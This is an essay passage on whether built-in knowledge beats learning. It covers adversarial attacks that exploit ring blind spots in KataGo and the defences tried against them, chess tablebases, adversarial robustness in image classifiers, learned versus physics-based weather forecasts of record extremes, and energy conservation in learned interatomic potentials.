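In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

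The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used in these games, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stray stones.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule into KataGo that forbids it to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. This version was only slightly weaker than the unpatched one, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it.

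The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It did just as well with the patch removed, so the patch had not caused the problem. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker still loses to human amateurs, which shows that it beats KataGo by exploiting a flaw rather than by playing Go well in general.

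### Rings of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The attacker first places a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

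People can use the attacker's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

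More search helps KataGo, but slowly. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits per move to ten million, reduced its losses to the attacker from about 97% of games to 72%. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The researchers could run only 50 games at this setting, so the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

KataGo's results in ordinary games showed almost no sign of this. Its creator, David Wu, estimated in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. The attacker makes one in nearly every game, so in terms of the bound on distribution shift, it makes these cases at least several hundred times as common.

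One commenter on that post objected that a frozen copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen might also lose to somebody who could practise against it millions of times. Nobody can run that experiment, and people may well have weaknesses that a long enough search would expose. But ordinary Go players avoid the program's mistake without special preparation, and Pelrine's wins show that an opponent can exploit it without access to the network. Engineers who replace a person with a program in a dangerous job would want to know about errors the person would not have made.

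### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The original attacker never beat the December 2023 network, but a retrained version won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

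Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, they trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, and KataGo then learned to resist that attacker. The final version reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's normal play, because the 2022 network it started from won 66% of games against the final version.

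The third defence changed the program's architecture. Most Go programs use convolution, which passes information only between neighbouring points in each layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of top professionals. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of games to a ring attacker.

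| Network under attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| December 2023, a year of practice with rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, a year of practice with rings | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, 17 months of practice with rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
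| May 2024, 17 months of practice with rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares for the 2022 network come from Tseng and colleagues, whose estimate of its training compute is higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate. The December and May win rates don't fairly measure whether KataGo got worse, because each network faced a different attacker. The transformer result is also weaker evidence of vulnerability than it seems, because the attacker had far more training than its victim.

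The defences did make attacks harder. Against the version with nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. If so, the solution would be more search and learning, as Sutton would expect.

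According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. In July 2026 the developers released the first official version that supports transformers, and on the KataGo training site they describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks, or evidence that they resist one. Their strength ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which may share the same blind spots and wouldn't try to exploit them.

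### Why the network may miscount

Wu suggested in 2023 that the network had learned a way of counting liberties that works for most groups but fails for rings. In a convolutional network, each point can pass a running count to its neighbours, which add their own liberties and pass on the total. The count stops at the ends of a line or branching shape, but in a ring it can come back to where it started and go round again, so the network counts the same liberties twice.

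Suppose KataGo's ring has four liberties, the attacker's group inside has three, and the two share none. It is KataGo's turn. KataGo needs three moves to capture the inner group and the attacker needs four to capture the ring, so KataGo can play elsewhere once and still win the race. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice and gets eight, KataGo will appear to have time for five moves elsewhere, but the attacker would capture the ring after the fourth.

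The correct method starts from one stone, adds every connected stone of the same colour, and collects the empty points next to them, counting each point only once. A programmer could write this in about a dozen lines. But it requires remembering which points have already been counted, and Wu thinks the network had little reason to learn to do this because the simpler method works in more than 99.9% of games.

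Wu was over 70% confident in this general explanation. He had found that the errors disappear if he edits a position to break the ring, even when the inner group stays surrounded. The vision transformer's failure counts against the part of the explanation about convolution. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, and that self-play is a more likely cause because a program that plays only itself seldom meets a dangerous ring. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that alternates convolution with a transformer, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than convolution alone but still vulnerable.

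### Would a hand-written rule help?

The rule against early passing is the best evidence in these experiments for the value of hand-written knowledge. It stopped the first attacker completely, whereas attempts to train KataGo out of the ring weakness left it open to new versions of the attack. However, the rule fixed only one weakness, and Wang and colleagues knew to write it only because a learned attacker had found that weakness.

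It is less clear what a rule about rings could achieve. KataGo already uses some hand-written Go knowledge. Its code marks groups that have one, two or three liberties and stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder, and the network receives these marks as part of its input. A ladder is a long chase across the board that earlier programs often misjudged. An exact liberty count for larger groups would be easy to add. If Wu's explanation is right, it should help in simple cases like the example above.

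But a network can fail to use correct information in its input. In the attack where KataGo gives away two stones, its loss depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's input includes which version of the rule applies and which moves the rule currently forbids. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the defence experiments, Wu reported that changing the rule in these positions did not change the network's predictions. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network never learned when it does.

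A rule that overrides the network avoids this problem, as the ban on early passing did, but there the engineers only had to forbid one move. With a ring, the program must choose among many moves, and a rule like "always capture the stones inside" would often waste a turn.

Counting liberties also does not settle whether a group will survive. Wu lists other factors that can matter, including the size of the ring, whether it encloses enough space of its own, whether the group inside is already dead, and how many liberties every nearby group has. He compares the number of combinations to that of capturing races in general, some of which are difficult even for professionals. A short exact rule could therefore correct the count and settle the simplest fights, but the rest would still need search. Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo with such a rule built in, so it is unknown whether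 the rule would remove most of the weakness or attackers would just switch to a more complicated kind of ring.

A traditional program that counts liberties exactly would presumably not make this mistake, but it would lose nearly every game against a strong player for other reasons.

### Endgame tablebases

The endgame tables that many chess programs consult, also known as tablebases, have no such gaps. Programmers compute each table in four steps:

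1. List every possible position with the chosen pieces, including whose turn it is, and mark the checkmates as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

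Each mark follows from the rules and earlier marks, so if the program has no bugs, the table has no wrong entries for an opponent to find.

Expert knowledge of the same endgames was less dependable. For more than a century, chess books treated certain positions with two bishops against a knight as draws. In the 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the table for this endgame and found that the side with the bishops usually wins, although it can take up to 66 moves. A program that included the experts' rule would have misjudged these positions, and no expert could have pointed out the error.

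Tablebases therefore give little support to hand-written knowledge in the usual sense. People supplied the rules of chess, which Sutton does not object to, and a general search procedure produced the tables using a lot of computation. The tables for up to seven pieces cover more than 400 trillion positions, and each extra piece multiplies that number by about 100, so tables for the full 32-piece game are out of reach.

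Exact rules are useful in a learned system too. KataGo cannot play an illegal move because its code checks every move against the rules. A model that learns chess only from records of games has no such check. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests such models with an opponent that always picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Engineers could prevent that failure with an ordinary legality check, without knowing in advance which positions cause it.

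Full-size Go has no equivalent of the seven-piece table in chess, because the board fills with stones instead of emptying. On a 7 by 7 board, KataGo's search has produced large books of opening moves. Their maker warns on KataGo's opening-book page that they are not a proof and almost certainly contain mistakes, though most of the main lines are probably optimal. A long search guided by a learned network can be right in nearly every position without guaranteeing that any particular answer is correct.

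### Image classifiers

Deliberate search still finds failures in language models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), automated attacks succeeded between 7% and 25% of the time even against the most resistant model. Image classifiers provide better evidence about what scale can do, because researchers have used the same test for years.

The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. An attacker may change the brightness of each colour in each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. A normally trained network that labels about 95% of the original pictures correctly can get almost all of the altered ones wrong. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, an account of the Go attacks from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, mentions that some people expected such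 weaknesses to disappear once systems became capable enough.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a program searches for the most damaging change to each training picture and the network learns from the altered picture. With this method, accuracy under attack rose from about 44% in 2017 to 74% in 2024, helped by larger networks and millions of artificially generated pictures. The 2024 network labels about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, so a gap of 20 points remains.

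The researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who reached 74% also fitted scaling laws to their results and found that robustness grows slowly and predictably with computation and should level off near 90%. They estimated from a small trial that people would also score about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer look like the original object. They extrapolated that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or more than 30,000 years on a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second.

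This estimate assumes 2024 methods, and better ones could reduce it a lot. It also covers only tiny pictures and a single kind of change, so the figure for a car's cameras could be very different. The improvement depended on searching for damaging changes during training. This fits the law of robustness, under which size alone does not guarantee smoothness. Still, scale improves worst-case performance here once developers train for it. Hand-written knowledge offers no obvious shortcut, because nobody has written rules that reliably recognise a cat even in unaltered photographs.

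## Weather forecasting: learned models against hand-written physics

Weather forecasting is the closest thing there is to a direct test of hand-specified world knowledge against learning, because both kinds of model forecast the same events and the outcome is known within days. It also has a strong hand-written rival, which the tests of language models and of KataGo lacked. Physicists worked out the equations that govern the atmosphere long before computers existed, and weather services have spent decades turning them into software. Since about 2022, networks trained on past weather have forecast temperatures, winds and storms, often more accurately on average than the hand-written models and with a small fraction of the computation.

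### Physics in the program and physics in the data

The best-known physics-based system is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution version divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres across, stacked in 137 levels. Starting from an estimate of the current weather, it uses physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move over a short time step, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. Approximate formulas, also written by people, represent clouds and other processes smaller than a cell.

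A learned model replaces the hand-written physics with a network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, typically 6 or 24. Its developers do not write in any equations of motion. Feeding the output back in gives a longer forecast.

Learned models still depend on physics through their training data. Nobody has complete measurements of past weather, so most networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics model that filled the gaps. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, note that this model has a resolution of about 31 kilometres and relies on approximate formulas for anything smaller. Most networks also start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. When a network outperforms a physics model, this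 therefore shows that the forecasting step doesn't need hand-written equations, but not that the network could have been trained without them.

The networks do not simply copy the physics. In a physics model, a tiny disturbance grows very fast, starting at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned models lack this butterfly effect. They also trained a network to reconstruct past weather from present weather. Doing this with the physical equations should be practically impossible, because small errors grow too fast when the equations are run backwards. The network remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for a similar network running forwards.

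They attribute this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so that a network learns how these motions affect the large-scale weather but not the rapid growth of errors they cause. They compared versions of Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. The version that moves forward one hour at a time behaved more like real physics, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps. Some of that gap may arise because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each adding some error. Still, the result fits Sutton's advice to let methods find their own approximations. It also means that a good average score is weak evidence that a network will behave physically in conditions unlike its training data.

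### Records and storms outside the training data

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested such conditions. They took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each place in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and looked at later cases that broke these records. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, reports that there were thousands of these cases. The study compared Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and a Chinese model named FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast.

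HRES predicted record heat, cold and wind better than the three networks did. The networks perform very well overall, but they underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin over the old record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explained that networks tend to stay within the range of past values, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The physical equations work the same way whether or not a record is broken. Sebastian Engelke, another of the researchers, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

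Hand-written equations should help with unprecedented weather, since Newton's laws are as true at 41°C as at 35°C. This reasoning applies less well to the approximate formulas for clouds or dry soil, which people have checked mostly against ordinary weather.

In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on tropical cyclones. They trained several copies of a network called FourCastNet on ERA5. One copy had all the data, one had no cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others lacked such cyclones in only one ocean basin. They then tested the copies on recent Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. All the copies were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The copies that lacked strong cyclones in one basin showed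 some skill in that basin, presumably because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

Because the copies differed only in their training data, this is the clearest evidence in weather forecasting that average performance can stay the same while performance on rare events collapses. But it covers only one older network, and the main comparison was between copies of that network, so it doesn't show how much better a physics model would have done on the same storms.

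Rare events can also differ among themselves. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts of typhoon tracks with ECMWF's for 104 storms in the Northwest Pacific:

| Type of track | Storms, 2020–2024 | Pangu-Weather's average error in position, compared with ECMWF's |
|---|---|---|
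| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

The result for sudden turns fits the idea that networks do well on average and badly on unusual cases, but the result for loops does not, even though loops are rarer. The samples contain only 14 and 7 storms, so either result could change a lot with another five years of data. Xu and colleagues think that networks capture large-scale winds well but not the fine structure of a typhoon, which matters more when the surrounding winds are weak. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to check because their paper is inconsistent about which model did better when the region's main high-pressure system was strong.

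### A mean against a single run

Critics of Zhang and colleagues object that the comparison was between different kinds of forecast. GraphCast learned by minimising squared error. If a forecaster says x and the temperature turns out to be Y, then

expected squared error = variance of Y + (x − mean of Y)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, so the best x is the mean of the possible outcomes given today's weather. A physics run such as HRES instead gives one possible outcome. It might show a record or miss it, but it doesn't average a hot day with a mild one.

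Suppose the record at some place is 40°C. Tomorrow there is a 10% chance of 41°C and a 90% chance of 35°C, and nobody can know more than that. The mean is 0.1 × 41 + 0.9 × 35 = 35.6°C. Over many such days, the mean squared errors of four forecasting methods would be:

| Method | On the days when the record falls | On all days |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 41 | 0 | 32.4 |
| Always say the mean, 35.6 | 29.2 | 3.24 |
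| Always say the median, 35 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Say 41 on a random tenth of days and 35 on the rest, like an ideal single run | 32.4 | 6.48 |

Always forecasting 41 is perfect on record days but ten times as bad overall as forecasting the mean. Anyone who checks only the days when a record fell will favour this method, because the check leaves out false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The third row is relevant to Pangu-Weather, which was trained to minimise absolute error. The best forecast by that measure is the median, which in the example gives no hint of a hot day.

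The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are also weaker evidence of a ceiling than they seem. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low on days selected for being extreme, and that the shortfall can grow as those days become more extreme.

However, the last row of the table shows that this reply is incomplete. On record days the ideal single run has a larger squared error than the mean, because it forecasts 35 nine times out of ten. This holds generally when both methods have the same information, since a random run adds its own variance to the error. The difference between a mean and a single run can explain why networks rarely forecast records, but it can't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken.

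HRES must have had some other advantage. It may forecast extremes too often, which helps on record days, and there is evidence that it does so for heat. It may have better information about local detail. Or the data used as the truth may be closer to its forecasts than to the networks' forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020. When forecasting temperature records two days ahead, the networks had smaller errors if ERA5 served as the truth, while HRES had smaller errors if ECMWF's operational estimates did. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. The evidence for physics in this comparison is therefore stronger for wind than for heat or cold.

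### Forecasts with many members

Weather services avoid the choice between a mean and a single run by issuing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. ECMWF's physics ensemble has 50 members, which start from slightly different conditions. On the day in the example, about five members of a perfect ensemble that size would show 41°C. Newer learned models produce ensembles too, and their developers train them to reproduce the whole range of outcomes. According to Physics World, Zhang and colleagues are now testing such models.

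Training a network to produce a range of forecasts seems to help. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made ensembles from older networks by adding small disturbances to their inputs. This narrowed the gap to the physics ensemble but did not close it, and a network trained to produce ensembles did better than the older networks with disturbed inputs.

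*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. The study tested two learned systems from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), up to five days ahead. A record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day.

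The comparison also included a corrected version of the physics ensemble. For each place, a simple statistical formula, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, shifts the ensemble's mean and adjusts its spread. Weather services routinely apply such corrections, so the corrected version is a fairer comparison than the raw one.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score over raw physics, three days ahead | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred, three days ahead |
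|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | – | 68 |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 139 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 105 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 103 |

The second column covers only days when a record fell, so it is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. An ensemble can do well on it by being too hot or too widely spread. The corrected physics ensemble appears to have done this to some extent, since it forecast 139 records for every 100 that occurred. The Brier score avoids this problem because it includes every day. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). By that score, the correction closed a little over half of the gap to WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 missed as few records as the corrected ensemble without forecasting too many.

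Temperatures in Britain first passed 40°C on 19 July 2022. As that day approached, the raw physics ensemble's range of forecasts narrowed and its error grew. In the forecasts for London made 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member predicted too low a temperature. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

These results are strong evidence against a general limit on what learned models can forecast, and they support Sutton's view more strongly than Zhang and colleagues' results do. The improvement came from training networks on a different objective, not from adding physics.

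But the results depend on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimates, the same data that developers had used to fine-tune both learned systems. Those estimates contain 795,818 record cases (each a place and time) for 2022, while ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the rankings were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Much of the drop in the learned models' scores came from forecasting records that appear in the operational estimates but not in ERA5.

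Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check. Against these, WeatherNext 2 again had better Brier scores for records than the raw physics ensemble, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. However, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for physics. Part of this failure is unavoidable, because a forecast for a grid cell cannot capture all the conditions at one thermometer, but it would still matter to someone planning for a hospital in a hot valley.

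Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the physics ensemble, also on land in 2022, and included cold and wind as well as heat. Two days ahead, all four scored better than the raw physics ensemble on record heat (by 18–34%) and record cold (by 34–41%). On wind, three scored 16–19% better, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. For wind records that exceeded the old maximum by a large margin, two of those three lost their advantage at longer lead times.

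About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that did not happen. When a record did fall, its forecasts were about 3% worse than those of the physics ensemble on a score covering the full range of temperatures. The other three learned models improved on both kinds of case. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but WeatherNext 2 did not give more warning of actual records in this test, though a safety engineer who heard that it was 21% better at forecasting record heat might reasonably expect it to.

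The two studies also describe opposite faults in the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast eight times too many records that beat the old one by a large margin. The findings may not conflict, because Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid and checked the forecasts against different data, and their figure rests on only 28 cases. Correcting the ensemble still requires knowing which fault it has.

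### Misses and false alarms

A fourth group set out to explain why studies of extreme weather keep reaching different conclusions. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared single forecasts from HRES and three networks on records in 2022, up to ten days ahead. One of the researchers, Zhongwei Zhang, had led the study that found physics superior. From the rates they report, one can work out what each model would do over a period in which 100 heat records occur:

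| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecasts the most records but raises nearly two false alarms for each one. The networks forecast far fewer records, so they miss more and raise fewer false alarms. The pattern is similar for cold and wind records.

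Biegert and colleagues found, as Zhang and colleagues had, that HRES generally did best when errors were measured only where a record was broken. But HRES did worst at longer lead times on a score that covers all days and emphasises values beyond the record. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of its total on that score. Misses were the largest part of the networks' totals, except for GraphCast on heat, where false alarms were.

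Neither score suits a safety argument. The first ignores false alarms, and the second penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. For most hazards, a safety argument would weigh misses more heavily. If a city doesn't expect a record heatwave, people may die because it didn't open cooling centres, whereas a false alarm mainly wastes money and loses some public trust. False alarms still matter, because people who have had many of them may ignore the next warning.

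Suppose a missed heat record is c times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1, the total penalty per 100 records is 47c + 99 for HRES and 73c + 11 for Aurora. HRES has the lower penalty once c exceeds about 3.4, and at that point it also beats the other two networks. For cold and wind, the same calculation favours HRES once c passes about 2. When c is 1, Aurora has the lowest penalty for all three. On these figures, someone who considers a missed heat record ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the hand-written physics of HRES, although Aurora has the better average score on temperature at most lead times.

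This calculation assumes that people use each forecast without adjustment. They could instead issue a warning whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more records but also produce more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues estimate that HRES and the networks contain roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that the models differ mainly in calibration. If so, adjusting the warning threshold could remove much of HRES's advantage.

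An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), supports this. They applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts for 2020 before scoring them. After correction, the forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings. But they fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows the best a forecaster could achieve. Fitting it in advance would be harder, especially for record-breaking events, because past data contain few examples.

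A good ensemble makes the choice easier because it gives a probability. If p is the probability of a record, not warning has an expected cost of p × c and warning has an expected cost of 1 − p. Warning is cheaper when

p > 1/(1 + c).

With c equal to 9, the rule is to warn when the probability is above 10%, and with c equal to 99, when it is above 1%. A developer does not need to decide how bad a missed heatwave is, because each user can apply a different c to the same forecast. The rule works only if the forecast probabilities are accurate for extreme events. An ensemble of 50 members is also coarse at these low thresholds, since it cannot show a probability between zero and 2%.

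### Cyclone tracks and cyclone winds

A forecast can be better in one respect and worse in another, and cyclones show this most clearly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on storms that had reached hurricane strength. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. The operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. Both models' advantage over the physics ensemble was larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect if learning worked only for common weather.

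Both learned models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, especially in the first several days of a forecast, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The spread of the learned ensembles also had errors, so it was not a reliable guide to the uncertainty. In an evacuation, a better track forecast helps officials choose which towns to warn, but people in those towns may stay if the forecast understates the winds.

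The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Developers later fine-tuned the two models on sharper operational data, but the models' winds were still closer to ERA5's than to those in the operational data. If this is the cause, the networks have inherited a limitation of the hand-written model that produced ERA5, and better data could remove it without adding equations to the network. Chalumeau and colleagues did not test this by retraining a model.

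Stronger cyclones usually have lower pressure at the centre. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational data. A correlation of −1 would mean that the storm with the higher wind always had the lower pressure. WeatherNext 2 learned the relationship between wind and pressure without anyone writing it in, even though its training objective scores each variable separately.

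The test covered only storms known to have formed, so it could not count false alarms. It also left out 12 storms because too few members of at least one ensemble contained an identifiable storm. Chalumeau and colleagues mention another recent benchmark, covering different models and seasons, in which an American physics ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles did. The 90% figure is probably not typical of every learned model.

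### Rare, but not the worst possible

The three October studies of records all rely mainly on 2022. A single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells and at several times of day, so there are far fewer separate events than cases. Wessel and colleagues' main results cover only heat. Temperature is one of the easier quantities to forecast because it changes smoothly from place to place. Almeida and colleagues found that learned models handled extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its physics ensemble since 2022, so a new comparison might favour physics more.

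A local record is often not very extreme by global standards. A temperature of 40°C was new to London but is ordinary in Baghdad, so a network trained on the whole world has seen many examples of it. To forecast London's record, the network has to apply what it learned in other places. The FourCastNet copies trained without strong cyclones in only one basin did something similar, while the copy trained without them in any basin failed. Forecasts of local records are therefore good evidence of how a network handles extremes, but they are little evidence of how it would handle weather that no place on Earth had during the training period.

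For that kind of weather, the argument for hand-written physics is stronger than the argument for learning, but it is supported by hardly any more test results, because such events have hardly ever happened. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. Doing this with WeatherNext 2 or GenCast, and scoring them against the physics ensemble on the removed events, would show whether training on the full range of outcomes also helps a network forecast an event stronger than any in its training data.

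## Building some knowledge into a learned model

A learned weather model and a physics-based one differ in many ways, so comparing their forecasts doesn't show which difference matters. Experiments that add or remove one piece of knowledge, while the system learns the rest, give a better estimate of how much that piece helps. The clearest examples come from chemistry, where researchers have removed two laws of physics from learned models of the forces between atoms. Removing conservation of energy makes simulated water heat up by itself, while removing the other law usually does little harm.

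### Two laws about atoms

Chemists simulate a material by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeating. A step is typically one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take far too long to run at every step. Researchers therefore train neural networks on quantum calculations for sample arrangements of atoms, then run the simulation with the forces the networks predict.

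*Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) points out that learning interatomic potentials differs from most machine learning because physicists already know the underlying law and only need a more efficient way to compute its results. Any knowledge taken from that law is exact.

Rotational symmetry is one such piece of knowledge. Rotating a whole group of atoms leaves its energy unchanged, and the forces rotate with the atoms. Engineers can build this symmetry in by restricting the network's internal quantities to ones that stay the same or rotate with the atoms. They can also let the network learn it through data augmentation, by adding randomly rotated copies of the training examples.

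The other is energy conservation. The forces on the atoms are the negative gradient of a single energy E that depends on all their positions r:

F = −∇E(r)

In other words, the forces push the atoms in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. If the atoms move around any closed loop and return to where they started, the total work done by the forces is therefore zero:

∮ F · dr = 0

Forces that conserve energy do no net work over a round trip, just as a walker's climbs and descents cancel on returning to the start. Engineers build this into a model by having the network output only the energy, which software then differentiates to get the forces. These forces conserve energy even if the network has learned the wrong energy. But differentiation makes each step take two to three times as long, so some developers train the network to output the forces directly.

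### Equal errors with different consequences

Suppose a particle on a spring circles a fixed point at distance r, and the true force pulls it towards the centre with strength kr. Model A makes the pull 0.4% too strong. Model B gets the pull right but adds a push in the direction of motion, equal to 0.4% of the pull. The force error is the same size in both models.

With model A, the orbit changes slightly and the particle never gains energy. With model B, the push does work on every lap equal to

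2πr × 0.004kr ≈ 0.025kr².

The total energy of the orbit is kr², so the particle's energy grows by about 2.5% per lap and doubles in about 28 laps. A test that measures only the size of the force error cannot distinguish the two models.

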